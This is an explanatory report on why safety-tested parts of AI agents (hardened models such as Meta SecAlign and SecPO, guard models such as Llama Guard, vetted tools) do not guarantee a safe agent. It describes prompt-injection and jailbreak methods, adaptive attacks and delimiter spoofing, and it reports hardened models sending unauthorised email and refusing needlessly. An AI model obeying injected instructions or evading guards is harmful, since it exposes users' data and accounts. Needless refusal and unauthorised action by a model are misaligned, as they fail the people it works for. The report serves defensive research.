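# Safety-tuned models and other pre-tested components in AI agents, and why safe parts do not guarantee a safe system

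## What agents are built from and what advance testing claims

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. For example, a chatbot can tell a user how to reschedule a meeting, while an agent can change the time in the calendar and write to the other guests. Companies that build agents seldom make every part. They license a language model from one supplier, take a text filter from another, and download connectors to email and databases. Many of these parts come with a safety test report. Pre-validation means testing a component before it is built into a particular system and relying on the result afterwards. The integrator, who combines the components into a working agent, has to judge how much of that result still holds.

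### One request through an agent

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, separates four layers of an agent: the model, the system-level guardrails and architectural choices around it, the harness, and the tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a colleague's latest email, find the file she wants and send it to her with a short reply.

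The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. For this request, it combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, any saved notes that look relevant, and the user's sentence into a single text. It passes this text to the backbone model, the language model on which the agent runs. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Instead, it produces a structured request to call the email tool with the colleague's name as the search term. The harness parses the request, checks it against its permission rules, runs the tool, adds the email to the text and calls the model again on the longer text. The model's next output is a request for a file search, and the one after that is a request to send a message. The loop ends when the model produces a closing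 answer or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components. It lists sandboxing and permissions separately because either can fail while the other works. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach, and permissions determine which actions within those limits need the user's approval. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete the wrong file in its own folder. The Forum puts sandboxing under guardrails, so the borders between layers are partly conventional. Sandboxing and permissions are both deterministic controls, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. A classifier that scans the colleague's email for suspicious instructions is a probabilistic control, and some attacks will get past it.

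An agent's short-term memory is the text that the harness feeds back to the model at each call, and its length is limited. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that a harness which drops old text to make room may drop the safety instructions at the top, so an attacker can sometimes remove them just by keeping the conversation going. Long-term memory persists after the session ends, so a false note saved during the email task can steer a payment task a month later.

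### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The colleague's email and the user's command reach the model in one stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes agent hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and outside data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the lack of separation by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the agent. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains instructions for the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them.

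In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words an input so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Usage varies. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that a jailbreak can be one kind or one goal of prompt injection, and many writers also speak of "direct" injection by the user. The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection still matters for testing. Forwarding an email is an ordinary action that becomes harmful because of who asked for it, so a model that reliably refuses weapons questions has no reason to refuse it.

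### Four kinds of pre-tested component

A hardened model is a backbone model with extra training to resist a stated kind of attack. For example, Meta trained Meta SecAlign to ignore injected instructions. A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not. An adapter is a small set of added weights, often in the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) format, that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. A vetted tool is a connector or plugin that someone has inspected and listed as acceptable. The Forum describes directories of such tools, to which users and companies can still add their own.

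Tests of these parts measure different things. For a hardened model, testers count how often attacks change its behaviour. For a guard model, they count missed attacks and false alarms. An adapter does nothing by itself, so it is always tested on a particular model. Vetting a tool means reading its code and description at one point in time.

The term "base model" has two meanings. Researchers who train models use it for a network that has been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions or refuse requests. Application builders often use it for whatever model their product runs on, which has usually had that training. Natanzi and Tang use the second meaning when they warn that a system can leak private documents even if the base model is safe. Under the first meaning, a "safety-tuned base model" would be close to a contradiction. The term "backbone model" avoids the ambiguity.

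### The anatomy of a test claim

A complete test claim includes the component, the harness it ran in, the inputs, the number of attempts the attacker had, and the failure rate. A slogan such as "blocks 99% of attacks" keeps only the component and the rate.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes its full test setup. It tested the language model GLM-5.2 in a date-stamped version of the open-source harness OpenClaw, running each of 128 sandboxed cases three times. Each case pairs a harmless user task with a hostile instruction in a file, message or plugin that the agent encounters during the task. The attacker's goal was achieved in 54.7% of runs, a share called the attack success rate (ASR). Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the runs. In a sample of 360 runs, its ASR verdicts agreed with fixed software checks 89.7% of the time.

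Every term in the claim can change after the test, including the component itself. Wibowo and Polyzos note that fine-tuning on very few examples can undo a model's safety training, and Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after vetting but is still trusted. An integrator may have no way to notice the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67% of the tool servers the security vendor Ox Security tracked in 2026 ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else could verify the code. Ox sells protection against such risks, so its figures deserve some caution, but a program on someone else's server is hard to inspect whatever the exact percentage.

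Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. When Bai and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from OpenClaw to another harness, Nanobot, its ASR fell from 54.7% to 12.6%. But Nanobot was not consistently safer. *ClawSafety* (2026), which used different cases and a different model, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of 40.0% in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Results also depend on the kind of work the agent does. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, no injection succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. For an agent that operates a graphical interface without added safeguards, the card reports a success rate of 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth.

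Published safety figures can depend partly on safeguards the supplier has put around the model. VentureBeat, citing the system card, reported that 31.5% of attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. An integrator who uses the model without those safeguards cannot assume the lower rate. The system prompt can also affect safety. Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model used through the programming interface without a system prompt.

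Harnesses do not always change a model's safety scores much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of harness, and scored more than 60,000 answers. Two of the harnesses changed the pooled safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently in large part because the splitting dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended form shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points, so some apparent changes in safety are changes in measurement. These benchmarks cover bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusal, with no attacker planting text in the agent's files, so the results don't contradict Bai and colleagues. The averages also hide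 large differences between models. On the flattery items, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

The model also matters. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of comparable tasks in the same harness, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

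### Inputs and attackers

A test set covers only the attacks that someone put into it. In *ClawSafety*, injections through a skill file (a set of instructions that extends the agent) succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55% of cases, compared with 45% through email and 20% through web pages. A test with web pages alone would have made the agent look far safer than it was. A large test set can also lack variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the output of two automatic attack tools. One tool had supplied 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. On 40 deliberately hard cases, the model trained on the larger set fell to as many as 19 attacks, and the other to at most 11. The researchers suggest, as a partial explanation, that the tools keep rewording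 a few tricks. Forty cases is a small sample, though the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

Static attacks are fixed before the test, while adaptive attacks are revised against the defence being tested, as a determined attacker would do. CAISI tried both on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest published attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack red teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but the gap between static and adaptive results remains. The researchers in the Help Net Security article also trained agents with their own method, after which off-the-shelf injections worked in less than half a percent of attempts. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases.

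### Counting attempts

Plain ASR usually allows one attempt per case. ASR@k allows k attempts and counts a case as lost if at least one of them succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.1%), an attacker who makes 800 attempts has about a 55% chance of getting through at least once, because the chance that all 800 fail is 0.999^800, or about 45%. When an attacker can send 800 emails at almost no cost, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one succeeds, rather than the chance for a single attempt.

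The formula can overestimate or underestimate the ASR because real attempts are not independent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that some cases are much easier to break than others. If one case in ten gives way 1% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the ASR has leveled off at about 10% after 800 attempts. Measured results show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The formula can also underestimate the ASR when an attacker learns from each failure, because later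 attempts then have a better chance than the first.

So the success rate at one attempt can't simply be scaled up. Feng and colleagues model the differences between cases with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. Under that assumption, the share of cases still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many cases are nearly immune. Using 100 attempts per case, they predicted the result at 1,000 with 86% less error than a baseline method. They also found that one jailbreak method was weaker than another at a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Reports also need to define the success rate, because some authors count a case only if all k attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this definition, which makes the rate fall as k grows.

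An average attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how harmful the successful attacks were. CAISI's average across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. An agent can also get a low ASR by stopping work at every odd-looking document, so careful tests report how many legitimate tasks it still finishes.

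### Why builders reuse parts anyway

Few integrators can afford to test everything from scratch, though with so many conditions attached to earlier tests, they might prefer to. CAISI worked with the security company Gray Swan and others on data from a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. A firm that wants an agent to handle its invoices can't commission testing on that scale, and it probably has nobody on staff who knows how to train a model against injections. It can use a component from a developer with that expertise and share the cost with the other buyers.

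Shared tests also make suppliers comparable. Developers' reports often use different measures. Anthropic gives hijacking rates by attempt and by scenario, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better. Gray Swan's public tracker puts many models through the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's rates for prompt injection within 15 attacks range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A difference that large is a sound reason to prefer one backbone over another, even if neither number will be the finished agent's failure rate.

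The integrator then joins the parts so that the output, state or authority of one affects another. This step, called composition, creates conditions that no supplier's test included. For example, the guard model screens text that a new tool has reformatted, and the hardened model runs with someone else's adapter and a memory full of old emails. Natanzi and Tang judge that defences aimed at single points "rarely compose". Since that allows for exceptions, the useful question is when a property of the parts carries over to the system.

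## A model trained to ignore injected instructions: Meta SecAlign and its successors

An integrator worried about prompt injection can start by choosing a backbone model trained to resist it. Meta SecAlign is an unusually well-documented example because its developers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley released the weights, the code and a full account of the training. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) present the model as a secure foundation on which others can build agents. This implies that the security they measured should carry over to products they have never seen.

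Meta SecAlign is part of a longer effort to make models treat text differently depending on its source. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user, and the user above third-party content such as web pages and tool results. It still lets a model follow an instruction from a web page if the instruction fits the user's request. Sizhe Chen's group wanted models to follow a stricter rule and ignore every instruction in untrusted data. Their first system, StruQ, gave untrusted data its own message type and fine-tuned models to ignore instructions there. SecAlign kept the message type and changed the training method. Meta SecAlign then applied an improved version of SecAlign to a model large enough to run agents.

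### Separating data from instructions

A chat model reads a single string of text. Before each call, the harness assembles that string from messages and puts markers, called delimiters, around each message to show its role. Llama 3, the model family Meta SecAlign is built on, has roles for the system prompt, the user and the assistant (the model's own replies). Chen and colleagues added a fourth role, called "input", for untrusted text. A developer needs about one line of code to put a fetched web page in an input message.

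An attacker who controls the page could type delimiters into it to make it look as if the input message has ended and a new user message has begun. To prevent this, a filter deletes every delimiter from the untrusted text and repeats until none remain, since deleting one can join the characters on either side into another. The filter is ordinary software, so it works the same way whatever the model does. But it recognizes only exact delimiters, so the model still has to learn to ignore imitations.

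Without further training, the model wouldn't know what the new role means, so the researchers trained it on 19,157 examples built from a public collection of everyday instructions. In one example, the user wants a recipe for a named dish, and the data is the single word "Omelette". To simulate an attack, the researchers added an instruction from an unrelated example, "What are the origins of yoga?", to the data. The original model generated both a good and a bad response, so nobody had to write or grade anything by hand. The good response was its answer to the recipe request with the clean data, and the bad response was its answer to the yoga question alone.

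The injected question comes after the data in 45% of the examples and before it in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, it follows a fake reply, as if the model had already answered the user's first request and the user had asked something new.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

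loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the full input, including the injected yoga question. The preferred response, y_w, is the omelette recipe, and the rejected response, y_l, is the answer about yoga. The expression π(y | x) is the probability that a model produces response y given input x. The subscript θ marks the model being trained, which has weights θ, and "ref" marks the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction is how many times as likely a response has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how far the model must move from its frozen copy before the loss becomes small.

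At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, each relative to the frozen copy. Over thousands of such pairs, the model learns the general pattern of following the user's instructions and ignoring those in the input message.

### Static results and a shortcut

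The training worked well against fixed attacks. AgentDojo simulates agents that handle banking, travel, office files and workplace chat. It pairs 97 user tasks with hostile instructions to make 949 cases, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted. The training cut the attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 14.7% to 1.9%. On SEP, a set of 9,160 everyday requests with a different injected instruction in each, the rate fell from 99.7% to 6.4%, even though the testers tried six phrasings per case and counted a success if any of them worked. The hardened model lost at most about two percentage points on tests of general knowledge. None of the training examples involved tools, so the AgentDojo result is good evidence that the training transfers from simple questions to agents.

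The 1.9% reflects both the model and the test harness, which repeated the user's request after the tool output to remind the model of its task. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion without the reminder, but an integrator who leaves it out shouldn't expect exactly the same rate. The hardened 70B model also completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original Llama. The researchers couldn't explain this gain and saw no such gain when they hardened other models.

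An earlier version of the model had an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo and would have ranked above the finished version on ASR alone, but it completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks. The researchers had put every simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last sentence of the last message if it was an instruction. This shortcut gave the right answer on every training example, but in AgentDojo the system prompt contains a list of instructions and the user's request comes last. When a user told the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning of the data removed the shortcut and raised task completion to 84.5%.

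The source of the sample responses mattered too. When the researchers had GPT-5 write them, ASR on SEP was 40.4%, compared with 6.4% when the original Llama wrote its own. They think that training on another model's responses mainly changes how Llama answers in general. An integrator who repeats the recipe with one change that seems sensible could therefore end up with a model that is much easier to attack.

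Meta SecAlign's resistance to prompt injection can be adjusted after training. The model is Llama with a LoRA adapter, which replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are small matrices of rank r and α is a scaling factor. Lowering α moves the model back toward the original Llama, which slightly improves general performance but lets more attacks succeed. Two products that both run Meta SecAlign 70B can therefore differ in how well they resist injection if they use different values of α.

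### What happened under adaptive attack

Chen and colleagues warned in 2025 that strong adaptive attacks could still break Meta SecAlign. An attack they tested that used the model's weights succeeded in 47.3% of cases on a benchmark where fixed attacks succeeded in 0.5%. Attackers without access to the weights soon did better. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026), which shares two authors with the Meta SecAlign paper, cites attack studies that put Meta SecAlign's attack success rate above 95%. In its own tests with three adaptive text attacks, the highest rate was 95.1%, for Llama 3.1 8B with the Meta SecAlign training, against an attacker with ten attempts per case.

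They also applied the Meta SecAlign recipe to a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and compared that recipe with their proposed replacement, SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization). This table shows ASRs for Qwen3.6-27B with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Test | No defence | Meta SecAlign recipe | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, static attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
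| SEP, static attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, worst of three adaptive attacks | 100.0% | 94.0% | 13.3% |

The adaptive AgentDojo test covered 80 cases, so 81.3% is 65 cases and 78.8% is 63. Meta SecAlign's training therefore stopped a persistent attacker in two more cases, although it had cut the static ASR by more than 90%. The SEP figures of 94.0% and 13.3% are each model's worst result and come from different attacks. SecPO's developers ran the whole comparison against their own group's earlier method, so it still needs outside confirmation.

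### Why the training held the model back

In the SecPO paper, Chen and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the DPO loss. Under certain assumptions, reducing that loss is equivalent to maximizing

E[ r(x_inj, y) − β · KL( π_θ(· | x_inj) ‖ π_undef(· | x_inj) ) ]

E is the average over injected inputs x_inj and the model's responses y. The function r rewards secure responses, and π_undef is the undefended model, used as the reference. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In most uses of DPO, this penalty keeps a model from losing its skills. But here the input contains an attack. When the undefended model reads "Omelette" followed by the yoga question, it tends to write about yoga, so the penalty pulls the trained model toward the behaviour the researchers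 want to remove.

The repair starts from an ideal model that the researchers call an oracle. When an input contains an injection, the oracle responds as if the injection weren't there:

π_oracle(· | x_inj) = π_oracle(· | x_clean)

When an input is clean, the oracle responds as the undefended model would:

π_oracle(· | x_clean) = π_undef(· | x_clean)

Combining the two equations gives

π_oracle(· | x_inj) = π_undef(· | x_clean)

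Nobody has an oracle, but the right-hand side can be computed from just the original model and the clean input. The researchers have both, because they made every injected example from a clean one. SecPO therefore replaces π_ref(y | x) with π_undef(y | x_clean) in both fractions of the DPO loss and changes nothing else. In the example, the reference model now receives "Omelette" without the yoga question.

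An invented example shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose the yoga question raises the log-odds that the original model prefers the yoga answer to the recipe by 50. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is then 5 lower under SecPO than under DPO. When training has raised that number to 5 under DPO, the strength of the correction from this example is σ(−5), or about 0.007. For the same model, the number under SecPO is 0, so the strength of the correction is σ(0) = 0.5, about 75 times as large. DPO has almost stopped correcting the model because the model has already moved far from its insecure starting point. SecPO keeps correcting it, with a focus on the examples where the injection influenced the original model most. In training runs on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the log-probability of the insecure response to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

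The proof that SecPO matches the oracle-based objective assumes unlimited data and a standard statistical model of preferences, which the training pairs may not fit. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Weak training attacks were also part of the problem. A stray question about yoga, for example, is a weak attempt to hijack an agent. In adversarial training, researchers attack the model during training and train it on the attacks that come closest to working. For each example, Chen and colleagues tried 240 versions of the injection against the current model and kept the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama 3.1 8B. They reused the resulting injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without a new search.

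Separate runs show how much each change contributed. On SEP with up to 800 attempts, one adaptive attack succeeded in 93.7% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe. The rate fell to 60.9% with the stronger training attacks and to 13.3% when the researchers also switched to the SecPO loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 89.1% to 29.2% and then to 12.3%. Average scores on six tests of general ability stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended models' scores. Instructions hidden in images never succeeded against the Qwen model in up to 1,600 attempts per case, even though its defensive training contained only text.

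Some attacks still succeed against SecPO, but the average cost per success rises from $5.92 to $34.90. That might deter a bulk spammer but is unlikely to deter someone who wants a company's payroll data. The researchers also released an 8-bit compressed version that runs on a single desktop graphics card. It had an ASR of 0% against static attacks on AgentDojo, but this is only partly reassuring because the Meta SecAlign recipe also did well against static attacks before adaptive ones broke it.

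### The label that the harness must supply

All these results depend on the harness putting untrusted text in the right role. Chen and colleagues define the problem so that the agent is told which parts of its input to trust, and they exclude cases where it has to work that out for itself. When they ran DTaP-Bench, a set of simulated agent tasks with attacks planted in many places, they put everything an attacker could have touched in the input role. Testers can do this reliably because they know where the attacks are.

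A working harness has to decide without that knowledge. The researchers' examples of trusted input include an email from someone the user knows. If the harness therefore puts the colleague's email from the earlier example in a trusted role, anyone who takes over her account can give the agent orders. A user may also paste a paragraph from a website into a request, or the harness may save a summary of a web page as a note and later load it into the system prompt. In each case, the attacker's words reach the model with a trusted label, and the model has not been trained to ignore instructions with that label.

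The integrator is also responsible for the delimiter filter. Chen and colleagues assume a well-written software library that stops any message from escaping its role. If the integrator's library doesn't do this, an attacker can put delimiters in the data to change its role label.

Labelling documents as untrusted can also make a product worse. Commercial models usually treat only the results of tool calls as untrusted, so to test them fairly, the Meta SecAlign team had to create a dummy tool that returned the document and ask the model to call it. On AlpacaEval2, a test of ordinary instruction following, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 69.0% to 44.6%. GPT-5's score fell by only 1.4 points, and Meta SecAlign's did not fall when it used its input role. An integrator who sees a drop like Gemini's has a good reason to put documents in the user message instead, which makes the product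 work better in demonstrations but removes the protection.

### When a correct label isn't enough

Even with perfect labels, it may not be clear what the agent should do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval isn't an instruction. The agent should act on it only if it is true, but the email reads the same whether it is true or false.

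Their argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five features to an agent's actions. An attacker can make an inappropriate action look appropriate by supplying a false value for any of them, such as a forged approval. The agent can't check these values when it decides, so no fixed rule can stop every attack of this type without blocking some legitimate requests. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian searched for emails that misrepresented the situation in this way, they achieved an attack success rate of 96.7% against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of static attacks.

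The argument is informal and depends on the premise that the agent can't check a claim. Sometimes a harness can check it, for example by looking up the approval in an expenses system that outsiders can't edit, or by asking the user. The argument is much stronger against the hope that a model can tell true claims from false ones by reading the text, which is what an integrator is most likely to expect of a hardened model.

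Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested Meta SecAlign 70B on 4,200 pairs of work emails. One email in each pair falsely claimed some authority, for instance by saying that company policy had pre-authorized the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other made a neutral request. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent shouldn't have sent anything. The original Llama sent a message in response to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. For SecAlign, the rates were 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claims added only a few points to each model's rate, so the gap between the models comes mostly from SecAlign's greater readiness to send email without permission. A test that counted only obeyed injections would have missed this problem. The researchers suggest that the training may have assumed a simpler setting than their system prompt, which allowed the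 agent to act under some conditions.

Hardening also made the model less likely to warn users about injections. In another test, the user asked for a summary of some emails and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any unauthorized messages, but the original Llama flagged 89.8% of about 4,300 injections, while Meta SecAlign flagged 54.6%. An integrator who relies on these warnings to discover attacks would get far fewer of the warnings after switching to the hardened model.

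Injections that stay close to the user's task succeed more often, even when they are plain instructions. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a workshop announcement based on notes that give a 10 a.m. start. An injection that asks for the same announcement with an 11 a.m. start looks like part of the job, unlike one that demands the single word "HACKED". With three attempts per case, the ASR for Meta SecAlign 70B was 3.2% on a baseline of fixed, mostly unrelated goals. It rose to 36.7% when the attacker wanted a false answer and 18.4% when the attacker wanted a harmful one, such as an announcement that reveals the organizer's private phone number. The researchers excluded errors that the model also made without an attack. The program that wrote the injections had access to a correct answer, which a real attacker would have to guess, but some of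 its contents are easy to guess, such as the fact that an announcement includes a starting time.

Meta SecAlign's training data may explain the gap. Its injected instructions come from unrelated examples, so a model can handle all of them by ignoring whatever is off-topic. SecPO does better on injections related to the user's task. In 481 DTaP-Bench cases of this type, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 12.3% for SecPO, compared with 55.1% for the Meta SecAlign recipe on the same Qwen model. In one case, the agent had to diagnose a patient and the injected text asked for a plausible wrong diagnosis, but the SecPO model gave the right one.

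The attacks that still get past SecPO often present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user wanted a software environment repaired, and a README file in the project listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a requirement for the tests to pass. The model wrote and ran the code and also completed the repair. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the user's task also succeeded, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

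An attacker may be able to steer an agent with false data alone. In a shopping test, the SecPO model found that the user's new shoes were rated 3.2, below the user's minimum of 4.0, and correctly bought a pair rated 4.4 instead. A seller could have influenced that purchase by faking ratings. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have solved prompt injection, and they say that getting a model to follow instructions in data only when the user's request allows it is still an open problem. Their disagreement with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is therefore less about what hardened models can do than about how many future attacks will consist of instructions a model can ignore.

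### Other training methods

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that become too cautious after hardening. In one example, the user asks the agent to change a password, which requires a verification code. The original model finds the code through its tools and finishes the job. The hardened model asks the user for the code, despite an instruction to complete the task alone. The researchers think training against injected instructions teaches a model to avoid acting on any guidance from a tool.

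Their method has the original model invent and solve tool-using tasks, including some that require it to follow legitimate guidance from a tool. They then train a copy to reproduce the original's probabilities for each next token (roughly, a word), whether or not the tool output contains an injection. The target is the same as SecPO's oracle, but RAISED copies the original model's behaviour directly, without a rejected response. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo ASR fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. The Meta SecAlign recipe gave a similar ASR of 1.1% but completed only 77.3% of the tasks. On five other tests of tool use without attacks, it did about as well as RAISED, so the loss depends on the kind of task. Dhouib and colleagues considered only static attacks, which Meta SecAlign already handled well.

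*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training an agent on explanations of its own mistakes. The developers first record what the agent does when it encounters an injection. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the agent's bad choices, and the agent trains on that explanation followed by the correct action. On AgentDojo, the method lowered the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B from 7.59% to 1.26%, slightly worse than the 0.95% for Meta SecAlign's 8B version. It did better than Meta SecAlign under an adaptive attack on another benchmark, InjecAgent, where its ASR ended below 20% and Meta SecAlign's exceeded 60%. This is again the developers' own comparison.

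The protection also depends on a setting that the integrator controls. When Wang and colleagues switched off the reasoning step in their version of Qwen3-8B, its attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%, close to the undefended model's 16.97%. An integrator who turns reasoning off to save money would lose most of the protection.

### Comparing with commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models to resist injection, but outsiders can't reproduce that training, and the published rates may include other safeguards. For Anthropic's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, only the 31.5% rate without added safeguards can be compared with a result for a hardened model on its own. OpenAI's robustness score for GPT-5.5 can't be converted into an attack success rate for a persistent attacker.

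Outside testing allows a rough comparison between SecPO and proprietary models. In the AgentDojo test with up to 800 attempts, Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in nine of the 80 cases against GPT-5.5, an ASR of 11.3%, and in seven against SecPO. They say GPT-5.5 has several proprietary defences, and a tester who can only send requests to OpenAI's service can't tell how much of the result comes from the model. For Claude Opus 4.7, they quote an ASR of 14.3% from another group, which used different tasks and attacks. On DTaP-Bench, they report ASRs of 7.6% for SecPO, 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for GPT-5.5, but each model ran in a different harness, which could account for part of the gap.

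Resisting injected instructions can also lead a model to leave tasks unfinished. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must adjust their plans to what they read, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for Qwen3.6-27B with no defence. Chen and colleagues inspected the failures and found that needless refusals contributed substantially to Opus 5's lower score.

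## Guard models placed around an agent: LlamaFirewall and NVIDIA's safety recipe

An integrator who rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it to resist attacks, but can run a guard model beside it. In the email example from the first section, a guard could check the user's request, the colleague's email when the tool returns it, the proposed call to send a message, and the final answer. The harness passes each text to the guard and acts on the verdict, for instance by dropping the email or asking the user to approve the message. The guard's placement determines what it can prevent. A check on the user's request can't catch an injection that arrives later in an email, and a check on the final answer runs after the message has been sent.

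### How a guard model learns to classify

Meta released Llama Guard, an early open guard model, in December 2023. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) wrote a policy with six categories of harmful content, such as criminal planning and illegal weapons. They took opening prompts from a collection of conversations published by Anthropic and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and named the category. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs.

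The guard's input contains the policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the agent. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer counts as criminal planning. The guard's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is used as a score. An integrator can choose the score at which the harness blocks a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but stops more harmless text.

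Inan and colleagues wanted the guard to apply whatever policy it was given, so in some training examples they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". An integrator can therefore write a different policy, but Meta's test results then no longer apply to the guard in use.

### From harmful text to harmful actions

A command that erases a disk contains no hateful or violent language. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on such a command depends on the surrounding text, although the important fact is that nobody can undo the action. Newer guards are therefore trained on records of agents using tools. TS-Guard, for example, checks each tool call before it runs.

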